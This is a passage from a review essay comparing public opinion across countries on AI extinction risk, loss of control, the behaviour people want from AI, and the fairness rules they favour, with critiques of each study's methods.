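Few pollsters have asked about the most extreme harms in more than one country. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* database has 1,785 survey questions from 50 countries. One group of 161 questions, from 37 countries, is about general feelings towards AI. The groups about extinction, superintelligence and loss of control have only 41 questions altogether, and none covers more than ten countries.

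The most useful comparison is the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*. Deltapoll interviewed about 1,100 adults online in each of nine countries for it in October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. Ipsos has asked people in more countries whether a "rogue" AI would cause serious trouble in the coming year. The World Economic Forum (2023) published an early result, and Ipsos (2024) published a later one. Public First polled Americans and Britons separately on when they expected human-level AI.

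| What people were asked about | Countries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US | Between 40% (Germany) and 56% (South Korea) agreed; no more than 13% disagreed anywhere |
| Worry about humans losing control of AI | The same nine | More than half worried in nearly all |
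| Serious disruption from a rogue AI in the coming year | 34 countries for 2023; international averages for 2024 and 2025 | 27% for 2023; 35% for 2024 and for 2025 |
| When human-level AI will arrive | US and UK | Average answer between 2023 and 2029 in the US, and between 2030 and 2039 in the UK |

The first question repeats a statement that many AI researchers and executives signed in 2023. People can agree with it without expecting extinction, just as they insure their houses without expecting a fire. The statement also mentions pandemics and nuclear war, which may make agreement seem like common sense. In Germany, at least 47 percent of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, or had no opinion, so "mostly undecided" would describe German respondents as well as "mostly in favour".

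General pessimism about AI is a poor guide to concern about catastrophe in South Korea and Germany. More South Koreans thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks than thought the opposite, yet South Korea had the highest agreement about extinction. Germans leaned towards seeing more risks than benefits, but Germany had the lowest agreement.

The figures for rogue AI are lower, partly because they cover only one year. For 2025, 49 percent of people considered nuclear conflict likely and 47 percent were worried about a pandemic. The rogue AI figure rose from 27 to 35 percent between the predictions for 2023 and those for 2024, around the time Pew and Ipsos recorded a jump in general concern. Some of the increase may come from changes in which countries Ipsos surveyed.

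All nine countries in the British government's survey are rich. Public First's 2026 poll suggests that people in emerging economies also fear losing control of AI, but without published percentages we can't tell whether they fear it more or less than people in rich countries. Almost all the evidence on attitudes to superintelligence comes from the United States. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safeguards, reports in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* that two-thirds of American adults worry that advanced AI is likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" without proper safeguards. All five questions in Ready Research's group on banning superintelligence also come from a single country.

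### Two small studies of China

In April 2024 two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 518 students there and 510 at Tsinghua University. They published the results in *China Brief*, a journal of the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. The two universities are China's most prestigious, so the students' opinions may matter for future policy but are a poor guide to what other Chinese people think. The researchers translated several questions from American surveys, so the answers can be roughly compared with those of Americans.

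Eighty percent of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society. Seventeen percent agreed that AI might threaten the existence of the human race, and 64 percent disagreed. When YouGov asked Americans a similar question, 17 percent considered extinction from AI "very likely" and another 27 percent "somewhat likely". The students had no option equivalent to "somewhat likely", so it is unclear whether to compare their 17 percent with the 17 percent of Americans who chose "very likely" or with the 44 percent who chose either answer.

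How high the students ranked AI catastrophe depended on what they were comparing it with. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. When they ranked the risks of AI, existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) received the second-highest number of first-place rankings. The students could therefore seem unconcerned or quite concerned about AI catastrophe, depending on which ranking is reported.

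Surveillance was the students' greatest worry, with 27 percent ranking it first. The true figure could be higher, because students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid and some may have hesitated to criticise surveillance. The translation also adds doubt. The researchers translated "transformative AI", which usually means AI that would change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, as *qianyan rengong zhineng* (前沿人工智能), or "frontier AI". A student could reasonably take this to mean the best chatbots of 2024.

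The other study, *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), compares China with Germany. Sixty people from China and 52 from Germany each rated 15 statements, drawn at random from a set of 71, about what AI might do in the next decade, such as "destroy humanity" or "raise the standard of living". They rated each statement for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value, and the researchers converted the ratings to scales from −100 to +100.

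The German participants saw more risk on average than the Chinese participants (18 points compared with 4) and less benefit (7 compared with 22). The largest gap was in overall value, where the Chinese average was +20 and the German average −12. The two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought the developments were, so the Germans weren't more negative simply because they thought the developments were more likely.

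The Chinese participants rated misuse by criminals as the greatest risk, and everyone who rated it gave it the highest possible score. AI that supervises people's private lives and AI that surpasses human intelligence both scored 40 among them. The German participants rated the supervision of private life riskier, at 73. They were especially hostile to AI that knows people's secrets, giving it the lowest possible value of −100, while the Chinese participants gave it +17.

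These scores are very uncertain because each person rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so each statement was rated by only about 13 Chinese and 11 German participants. With so few ratings, a few statements will get extreme scores by chance. German participants gave one of their highest risk scores, 83, to AI that increases social justice, which is hard to explain unless they misread the statement or doubted that AI should decide what is just.

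Brauner and colleagues also estimated how perceived risks and benefits related to overall value. In the Chinese sample, risk and benefit had almost equal weight (standardised coefficients of −0.46 and +0.48). In the German sample, benefit counted about twice as much as risk (+0.72 and −0.34). If this holds for larger groups, Germans may be cautious mainly because they doubt that AI will be useful, and reassuring them about safety wouldn't be enough to persuade them.

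But the researchers recruited participants through their own social networks, and a Chinese graduate student passed the survey on to friends, colleagues and relatives. Most of the Chinese participants were women and most of the Germans were men. The averages can therefore suggest hypotheses, but they shouldn't be read as national estimates. GlobeScan surveyed far more people, but its question was about the dangers of AI in general, so the answers can't show whether Chinese people fear criminals or surveillance more than loss of control.

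### Why extinction ranks low

People may rank extinction low because they don't believe AI could cause it, have never thought about it, or see other problems as more urgent. Each explanation has some support, and how people react to news about AI would depend on which one applies to them.

Disbelief was clearest among the Chinese students, nearly two-thirds of whom rejected the possibility. The German participants in Brauner's study also considered it one of the least likely of the 71 developments. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude from earlier research that both the public and experts consider catastrophic risks from AI unlikely.

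Unfamiliarity seems to matter too. In Public First's 2024 British poll, 40 percent of respondents said they hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying to build superintelligence. The large undecided group in Germany also suggests that many people had no settled opinion. If so, opinions could change quickly. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival rose by 10 points after six years of tracking, in the year when ChatGPT and warnings from AI scientists were constantly in the news. People who firmly disbelieved in the danger would have been less likely to change their answers.

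Trippenbach and colleagues tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children did best and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They were looking for messages that would mobilise the public to demand AI regulation, and a message can fail to do that even if people believe it.

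The fear of death also can't explain why AI ranks below nuclear war, which is just as deadly. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear weapons have already destroyed two cities, so people can picture the danger. On this account, AI ranks lower mainly because people haven't experienced an AI disaster. That would also help explain why people rank pandemics above AI, since nearly everyone has now lived through one.

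Open questions show what people think of without being given a list. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An estimated 58 percent would name climate change, 42 percent nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37 percent pandemics, 10 percent natural disasters and 9 percent AI. Someone who considered AI the fourth most likely cause would not mention it, so 9 percent is a minimum for the share who take the danger seriously.

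The result is compatible with Public First's finding that many people across 15 countries described AI taking control. People often think of losing control when they think about AI, even if AI seldom comes to mind when they think about extinction. It is less clear what they mean by control. One person may fear a machine that nobody can switch off, and another may fear an employer's software that decides who gets a shift. To compare countries, researchers would need to sort such answers by the same rules in every language and ask people who mention control to describe what they think would happen.

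## How people in different cultures want AI systems to behave

Researchers can study alignment by asking ordinary people whose wishes an AI system should follow and how it should act. They can't infer the answers from whether someone fears a loss of control, because two people with the same fear may disagree about whether a chatbot should seem to have feelings, which requests it should refuse, or whether it should promote any values at all.

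### Control over AI and connection with it

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a theory about how people see themselves. In the independent model, people see themselves as separate individuals who act on their own goals and change their surroundings to suit them. In the interdependent model, people see themselves as connected to other people and things, and adjust to them. Earlier research associates the first model with European Americans, the second with Chinese people, and a mixture of both with African Americans.

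Ge and colleagues reasoned that AI is part of a person's surroundings. So they expected people with an independent view to want an AI that waits for instructions, and people with an interdependent view to be more comfortable with one that acts on its own and influences them.

In the first test of the theory, 373 people chose between seven pictures of how a person and the environment should influence each other. On a scale where 7 meant the person strongly influences the environment, European Americans averaged 4.5, African Americans 4.2 and Chinese participants 3.6. All three averages were within half a point of the middle, so the groups leaned in different directions but didn't hold opposite views.

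The main study had 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese participants. Each read about a future AI for one of six purposes, such as managing a home, teaching or protecting wildlife. They rated how important it was for people to control the AI and to feel connected with it, then picked the description closer to their ideal AI from each of nine pairs.

| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
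|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Prefer AI with feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Prefer AI with autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Prefer AI that also needs care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |

The Chinese participants wanted control almost as much as connection. European Americans also wanted control but cared much less about connection. Stanford HAI's *How Culture Shapes What People Want from AI* (2024) reports Ge and Xu's conclusion that developers who assume everyone wants a tool to command are following the habits of middle-class European Americans. But the questions were about helpful systems at home or at work, so the answers don't show that people who want a home assistant with some autonomy would accept an AI that nobody can stop.

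To compare a gap between groups with the spread within them, one can divide the difference between the averages by the typical standard deviation:

*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*.

For connection, the Chinese and European American averages differ by 1.20 and *s* is about 1.03, so *d* is about 1.2. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a random Chinese participant would rate connection higher than a random European American about 79 percent of the time. For control, *d* is about 0.5, and a random European American would give a higher rating than a random Chinese participant about 65 percent of the time. Both figures would be 50 percent if the groups did not differ.

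Ratings also differed within the United States. African Americans rated connection about half a point higher than European Americans did, which is more than 40 percent of the gap between European Americans and Chinese respondents. An "American" average would depend on who was in the sample.

The Chinese participants, recruited in Beijing, were younger than the European Americans (32 on average, compared with 40), reported higher positions on the income scale, and were mostly men. The differences in preferences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, but the groups may have differed in other ways. The forced choices may also have exaggerated mild preferences.

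Google's 13-country survey and Meta's five-country survey are far larger, but neither included these questions, so they can't confirm the figures for control and connection. The small study by Brauner and colleagues gives some indirect support, since its Chinese participants were much less hostile than its German ones to AI that knows people's secrets.

### Making people choose

Rating scales let people call everything important, so other researchers have made people choose between competing options. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, for instance a child or an elderly person. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018. People in 233 countries and territories had made about 40 million decisions.

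Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their average answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one included Latin America and France. People in all three tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern one.

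The clusters are poor evidence of national opinion because the visitors chose to take part. They were disproportionately young, male and well educated, and they needed an internet connection and an interest in moral puzzles. Like the Inglehart–Welzel map, the clusters don't show variation within each country.

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used forced choices to study more ordinary situations. The researchers asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to imagine a medical treatment, a loan application or a university course. Each person then chose 11 times between two AI systems. Each system's description listed four of 11 ethical principles common in AI guidelines, such as privacy, transparency and sustainability.

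From these choices, the researchers estimated a weight for each principle. If *V*_A and *V*_B are the sums of the weights in the two descriptions, the probability of choosing system A is

*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*V*_A − *V*_B)).

Privacy had the largest weight across the four countries (0.23), followed by justice and fairness (0.18) and transparency (0.16). Solidarity, the baseline, had a weight of zero. These preferences are weak. When two descriptions differ only in that one includes privacy and the other solidarity, people choose the one with privacy about 56 percent of the time (about 60 percent for Australian participants and 52 percent for Chinese participants).

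People in China gave the most weight to justice and fairness (0.14), followed by transparency (0.13), and gave less to privacy (0.08) and avoiding harm (0.04). Australians gave about 0.37 to privacy and 0.36 to avoiding harm. Germans were close to the overall average, and the only clear difference between Americans and that average was that Americans gave more weight to trust.

Chinese participants gave below-average weights to nearly every principle. They may care less about these principles, but careless answers would also lower the weights, because random clicks favour no principle. The order of the principles within China is better evidence of what participants value, since random clicks shrink all the weights together without changing their order.

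Translation could have affected even the order. The principle of avoiding harm was headed "non-maleficence" in English and *Kein Schaden* ("no harm") in German. The Chinese heading, *wu eyi* (无恶意), means "no malice", and few people would think to ask for that from a bank's software. The text below the Chinese heading did mention unintentional harm. It also used the word *anquan* ("safety" or "security"), but so did the description of privacy, where the English version said that user data was "secure".

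Carroll and colleagues then grouped participants by their choices, without using their country. Of the participants, 13 percent cared mainly about privacy, 8 percent cared mainly about avoiding harm, and 32 percent gave moderate weight to almost everything. The remaining 47 percent showed no clear preference except a slight one for developers who accept responsibility. The researchers call these people "ethically disengaged" and suggest that they trust institutions to oversee AI. Some may have been inattentive, since the study checked attention only at the start.

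By these estimates, about 64 percent of Chinese participants were in this last group, compared with 50 percent of Americans, 40 percent of Germans and 35 percent of Australians. The differences between countries are large, but every group had members in all four. The weight on avoiding harm also varied with the AI's purpose. It was 0.24 higher for medicine than for finance, not much less than the 0.32 gap between Australia and China.

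### Accuracy, safety and values in Germany and the United States

Two rich Western countries can also differ. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024 how important four features were when they chose an AI service, on a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

| Feature | US average | German average | Gap | Gap divided by typical spread |
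|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Efforts to reduce bias | 5.54 | 4.75 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Encouraging positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Americans put accuracy first and Germans put safety first, though only narrowly. Even for accuracy, where the two countries differed most, a randomly chosen American would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen German only about two-thirds of the time. For safety, the American's rating would be higher 56 percent of the time.

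Ratings of safety differed more by sex than by country. In a statistical model that included both, women rated safety about half a point higher than men did, and Americans rated it a quarter of a point higher than Germans did.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch attribute much of the gap to experience with AI. Twenty-seven percent of the Germans never used AI, compared with 11 percent of the Americans, and Germans who used AI frequently gave answers closer to the American ones. If that explanation is right, the gap will shrink as more Germans use AI, and it is weak evidence of lasting cultural differences. The two samples also came from different survey companies, so the American panel may have attracted people unusually interested in technology. It is less likely that Americans just give higher ratings in general, because the two countries hardly differed on social values.

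Strong supporters of free speech favoured safety measures slightly more than other people did. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not regard a chatbot's output as speech that deserves protection. If so, opposition to removing social media posts would be a poor predictor of opinions about AI.

The question about social values didn't specify which values the AI should encourage. An American campaigner for racial equality and a conservative who wants more respect for religion could both answer 7 and still object to the values the same chatbot encourages.

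### What AI should never depict

People can also want AI systems to avoid some subjects. In *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, a study for Google, van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) asked 5,629 people in 13 countries whether there were aspects of their culture that generative AI should never represent. The survey ran from September 2024 to January 2025.

| Country | Yes | No | Not sure |
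|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 23% | 41% | 36% |
| South Korea | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| United States | 32% | 35% | 33% |
| Germany | 33% | 37% | 30% |
| Nigeria | 34% | 45% | 22% |
| Japan | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| India | 39% | 39% | 21% |
| Italy | 41% | 32% | 28% |
| United Arab Emirates | 42% | 33% | 25% |

Cameroon had the highest share of "yes" answers, at 43 percent, but only 56 people took part there. The figures are closer to a three-way split than to the "significant global consensus" that Van Liemt and colleagues describe on keeping some parts of culture off limits. Two Americans picked at random would give the same answer only about a third of the time.

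Respondents who said "yes" most often mentioned religion and tradition, including sacred texts, rituals and symbols. A Nigerian respondent named prayers, and a French respondent named the church. Others wanted AI to avoid painful history, such as slavery in the United States, Hitler in Germany and massacres in Indonesia. A Brazilian respondent objected to samba and Carnival being shown commercially and out of context, which is a request for careful treatment more than for avoidance. One German respondent wanted no pictures of people at all because there are so many fakes.

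A respondent in the United Arab Emirates named the pyramids and other Egyptian monuments. Most residents are foreigners, so this person was probably thinking of Egyptian culture, but the answer still counts towards the Emirati figure.

Forty-eight percent of respondents included religion or tradition among the three identities most important to their culture, but the share was 32 percent in Italy and South Korea and 68 percent in Indonesia. About two-thirds of those who chose religion or tradition also considered it a sensitive subject for AI.

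Small differences between countries are hard to interpret because the samples differed in age. All the Nigerians were under 35 and more than half of the Americans were under 25, while the German sample included all age groups.

Van Liemt and colleagues propose adjusting how readily a model refuses requests according to the user's location. Their results are a good argument against relying on location alone. If an image generator refused all religious pictures in Italy because 41 percent of Italians want some limits, it would frustrate many of the others, and perhaps also those among the 41 percent who were thinking of images of Hitler or family photographs. A setting that users can change would deal better with disagreement within a country, though it wouldn't satisfy someone who doesn't want anybody to generate a sacred image.

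### What people ask for in their own words

All these surveys offered respondents a list of principles or features. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, instead let people write their own instructions for an AI and then talk to real models. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through an online platform. The British and American samples of 300 people each matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity, according to the follow-up paper *PRISM-X* (2026). The other 900 participants came from dozens of countries, with too few in most of them to measure national opinion.

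Before they used the models, participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. They largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings between 86 and 89 and standard deviations of about 15. They disagreed more about how important it was for a model to align with values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. If those ratings followed a bell curve, about a third of participants rated it below 43 and another third above 65.

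In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) classified the instructions that these 1,500 people wrote. Forty-nine percent asked for truthfulness, but no other request came from more than a quarter of them. Eighteen percent didn't want AI to influence users or take sides.

Even the people who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument, and a few wanted unpopular views they thought others were suppressing. A chatbot that reports the medical consensus on vaccines would please the first group and might annoy the last.

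People also disagreed about the human qualities that Ge and colleagues had studied. Of the 15 percent who mentioned whether AI should resemble a person, 57 percent wanted it to, 33 percent didn't and the rest had mixed feelings. Some asked for warmth and emotional support, while others found a friendly machine "very creepy". Because the sample was mostly Western, this disagreement can't simply be between East and West. People were similarly divided over guardrails, the limits that developers place on what a model will say. Of the 11 percent who mentioned them, 65 percent wanted them and 23 percent rejected them, often as censorship.

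Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found a few regional differences. People in Germanic Europe were 21 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to ask for prudence, such as admitting uncertainty, and Latin Americans were 13 points less likely to ask for truthfulness. They ran many comparisons without prior hypotheses, so some of these differences could be due to chance. People who don't ask for something may also take it for granted rather than be indifferent to it.

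### Comparing actual answers

After writing their instructions, the PRISM participants started conversations on topics of their choice, including controversial ones. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale. The resulting preference dataset records which answers people liked better, and developers can use it to train models. It contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

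People's stated priorities don't predict these ratings well. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the qualities participants called important in the survey and the reasons they later gave for preferring an answer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations. Twelve answers contained factual claims, and nine of those answers had at least one error. Twice, the participant preferred the answer with the most errors. The sample is tiny, but it shows how a model that learns from people's choices could become less truthful even though truth is their most common request.

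A preference dataset also can't record a preference for an answer that nobody offered. Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a bereavement and would like an answer that draws on their faith. If all four answers are secular, the data will show only which secular answer they preferred.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, 2025) tested how often this happens by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel advice, with four possible answers to each. For most requests, the researchers had prepared one answer at each end of an axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map and a balanced one in between. The fourth was the ordinary answer from Meta's model, Llama.

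In all five countries, the typical preference was close to balanced, with many people on each side of both axes. Americans who preferred traditional answers therefore had more in common with like-minded Indians than with many other Americans.

Some of this spread is chance, because each person's position on an axis is based on only about seven choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone who picked at random between the three prepared answers would be at least 0.2 from the middle about a quarter of the time. The main analysis also left out the cases where people preferred the Llama answer, so it may understate how many were happy with the answers models already give.

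The models varied much less than the people. Zhang and colleagues gave the same requests to 21 models from various companies, and almost all the English answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41 percent of people scored at or above the lowest model score on each axis. The other 59 percent preferred answers that were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than those of any model. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly, and some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

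A simple change to the instructions made the answers more varied. When the researchers sampled four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 percent of the time. Asking a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60 percent. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so developers can see where people disagree before averaging their judgments. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study had mostly rated different conversations, which makes it harder to tell differences in taste from differences in what the models wrote.

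## What counts as fair treatment by AI in different countries

When Carroll and colleagues had people choose between AI systems, their Chinese participants gave justice and fairness more weight than any other principle. Those choices don't show what the participants would accept as fair. Two people who both want a fair hiring system may disagree about which groups it should protect, such as castes or races. Even if they agree on the groups, they may disagree about how to protect them, for instance by ignoring an applicant's caste or by reserving jobs for castes that have long suffered discrimination.

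The claim that fairness "differs between cultures" can mean that they disagree about which groups to compare or about which principles of fairness to apply. If only the groups differ, a developer can run the same test with caste in place of race, but if the principles differ, passing that test won't satisfy everyone.

### Equal selection rates

Demographic parity, one of the standard measures of fairness, requires a system to select the same share of people from every group:

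*P*(selected | group A) = *P*(selected | group B).

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and an AI system chooses 60 of them for interviews. Under this rule, it should choose 40 men and 20 women, or 20 percent of each group. Other rules divide the interviews differently. The table assumes that 90 of the men and 60 of the women are qualified, and that the system chooses only qualified people.

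| Rule | Men invited | Women invited | What is equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 30 | 30 | The number of people invited |
| Demographic parity | 40 | 20 | The share of all applicants invited (20%) |
| Equal opportunity | 36 | 24 | The share of qualified applicants invited (40%) |

A stricter version of equal opportunity, called equalised odds, also applies to unqualified applicants. If the system invites 10 percent of the unqualified men, it must invite 10 percent of the unqualified women too.

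To check selection rates, someone has to know which group each applicant belongs to and trust that the records describe them accurately. The check does little for applicants unless they can complain about an unfair result and get it corrected.

The first of these assumptions can fail even in a rich country. For *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders*, Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) asked people in four countries about fairness, but left ethnicity out of the French questionnaire because French law did not let them collect data on race. An employer under the same restriction could compare men with women but could not compare racial groups.

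### Caste, class and shared phones in India

All three assumptions often fail in India, according to Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*. The Google researchers interviewed 36 experts, including computer scientists, activists and lawyers, who had 10 to 30 years' experience in social justice or with marginalised communities. They also examined Indian policies, news reports and existing AI systems.

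Research on fairness in AI has mostly compared races and sexes, the divisions that dominate American debate. Sambasivan and colleagues list seven characteristics for which Indians face discrimination: caste, gender, religion, disability, class, ethnicity, and gender identity and sexual orientation. Three of these are examples of characteristics that an AI system can pick up even when nobody enters them.

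| Axis | Population figures in the study | What can reveal it | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caste | 17% Dalits (ranked lowest), 8% Adivasis (indigenous peoples), 40% other disadvantaged castes | Surname, occupation, neighbourhood | Safety apps mark Dalit areas as dangerous, which may attract excessive policing |
| Religion | 80% Hindu, 14% Muslim | Name, clothing, spending on pork or beef | Safety apps mark Muslim areas in the same way |
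| Class | 30% below the poverty line | Language, literacy, type of phone | Lending apps favour the habits of middle-class users |

Clues about people that are reliable in one place can mislead in another. Many American postcodes are fairly uniform because of past segregation, while Indian postcodes often contain both slums and expensive houses. One interviewee said that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but marks its owner as the richest person in a village.

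Many people are missing from the data. Half of India's population had no internet access at the time, and about two-thirds of internet users were men. Suppose 300 men and 300 women in a district want a loan, but only 200 of the men and 100 of the women can use a lending app. If the app approves half of the applicants in each group, it satisfies demographic parity. But 33 percent of the men who want a loan get one, compared with 17 percent of the women.

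Some people's data is recorded as someone else's. Apps often treat a phone number as a person, but Indian women often borrow phones, and some families share one. When officials collect data door to door, the male head of a household may answer for a woman, and the official records his answers as hers. Some women took out loans in male relatives' names to avoid bias against women, then repaid the loans themselves. The lender's records would credit those repayments to men, so a model trained on those records would underestimate how reliably women repay.

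Making a complaint was also difficult. One interviewee described a blind passenger who wanted to pay for a taxi electronically. The driver insisted on cash and left, and the passenger had no way to report it. Another said that when a central computer system stops people's welfare payments, they don't know what went wrong or whom to ask. Local officials used to help with such problems, but some AI systems had removed them from the process.

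An American who shared a phone or lost a welfare payment without explanation could object to these failures for the same reasons as an Indian, so the objections don't depend on Indians having an unusual idea of fairness.

One part of the study concerns a different rule, India's reservations, which are quotas that the constitution allows for disadvantaged groups. Nearly all the interviewees discussed them as a way to make algorithms fair. In the hiring example, a 30 percent quota would give a group 18 of the 60 interviews. If the group made up 20 percent of the applicants, demographic parity would give it only 12. The US Supreme Court has banned various quotas, so a hiring system that follows Indian practice might break American law.

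Sambasivan and colleagues mostly report that "many" or "several" experts made a point, without counting them. Their study is good evidence that these problems exist, but it can't show how common they are or whether most Indians would want an AI system to apply quotas.

### Health AI and colonial history in Africa

A list of groups written for the United States also fits most African countries badly. Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues point out in *The Case for Globalizing Fairness* (2024) that about 80 percent of Africans are black and that most Africans identify by nationality or ethnicity more than by race. A developer who compared a medical system's accuracy for black and white patients in Ghana would have few white patients to study and could miss large differences between ethnic groups.

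Asiedu and colleagues reviewed earlier research to find axes of disparity that matter for health. Some, such as colonial history and national income, separate African countries from Western ones. Others, such as ethnicity, language, education, and whether someone lives in a city or a village, divide people within a country. The researchers then surveyed 57 experts, interviewed 28 of them, and surveyed 672 members of the public in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa in November 2023.

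The experts were far more worried about bias than the public was. Depending on the axis, 52 to 90 percent of experts thought it very or extremely likely to affect how well AI works for Africans, while only 18 to 36 percent of the public said it would make an AI health tool work better or worse for them.

Part of this gap comes from the questions, since the experts were thinking about Africans in general while members of the public answered for themselves. A Kenyan graduate could believe that AI will fail people who can't read and still answer, correctly, that education won't be a problem for them personally. The survey also left out most of the people the experts were worried about, because everyone in the public sample had finished secondary school, read English very well and already knew something about AI.

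Opinions about colonialism differed even more:

| View | Experts interviewed | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Colonial history affects AI, or has a definite link with it | 57% | 9% |
| Maybe | 7% | 36% |
| No | 36% | 55% |

Experts who saw a connection to colonialism mentioned dependence on foreign money and technology, foreign companies' use of African data, and colonial rulers' favouritism towards certain ethnic groups, which still affects who gets education and health care. Those who didn't said that colonialism ended long ago or blamed corrupt leaders. An Ethiopian expert said the question did not apply to Ethiopia because it had never been a colony.

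The figures for experts come from only 28 people, so the true share who see a link could easily be 40 or 75 percent. The experts could also develop their answers in a long conversation, while the public filled in a survey. Even so, the 48-point gap is too large to be explained by sample size. South Africans, who lived under apartheid until the 1990s, were the most likely to see a definite or possible link (61 percent). Researchers who describe "African" views of fair AI should therefore say which country they studied and whether they asked experts or the public.

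### Experiments on rules for AI

Some scholars argue that the principles themselves vary. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite Han, Kaas and Wang's *A Cross-Cultural Examination of Fairness Beliefs in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) to support the view that communities may want to shape AI differently. Despite its title, the chapter argues mainly from philosophy and existing research. It contrasts the technology industry's universal formulas for fairness with Confucian ethics, which emphasizes virtue more, and proposes that people also judge fairness by whether they can understand and contest a decision.

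Sasaki and colleagues asked people which fairness rules they preferred, using a marketing company to recruit 1,000 participants in each of China, France, Japan and the United States. The participants read simple explanations of equal numbers, demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. They then chose the most suitable rule for hiring salespeople, for giving awards to employees, and for a school art prize in which some children had artists as parents. The most popular rule overall was equalised odds in China, equal numbers in France, and equal opportunity in Japan and the United States.

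Country was more strongly related to people's choices than gender or religion, but Sasaki and colleagues don't give an effect size. They suggest that the French prefer equal numbers because French employers often aim for a balance of men and women. They had expected China to resemble Japan, and France to resemble the United States, but Japan and the United States were more alike.

The French result may be largely an error. The researchers kept only people who answered at least four of eight comprehension questions correctly, which left 512 in China, 496 in Japan, 284 in the United States and 241 in France. If each question had four possible answers, someone guessing at random would pass about 11 percent of the time. If everyone who failed was guessing, then about 97 of the French participants who passed, or 40 percent, would have been guessing too, compared with 12 percent of the Chinese.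 That assumption is pessimistic, but careless or confused people would probably choose equal numbers most often, because it was the first rule on the list and the easiest to understand. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

Another problem is that the published English questionnaire describes demographic parity in the same words as the equal-numbers rule, including the example of 100 men and 100 women. If the American participants saw this text, some may have confused the two rules.

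Most people's idea of fairness evidently depended on what the system was deciding. The share who chose the same rule in all three situations ranged from 30 percent in the United States to 40 percent in Japan, though this is well above the 6 percent expected from random choices between four rules.

### Luck and merit

The best evidence that principles of fairness differ between countries comes from an experiment about redistributing money, not about AI. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Participants, reached through the Gallup World Poll, made a real decision about whether to redistribute money between two other people (Science Norway, *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*). In some cases the richer person had performed better at a task, and in others that person had won a lottery.

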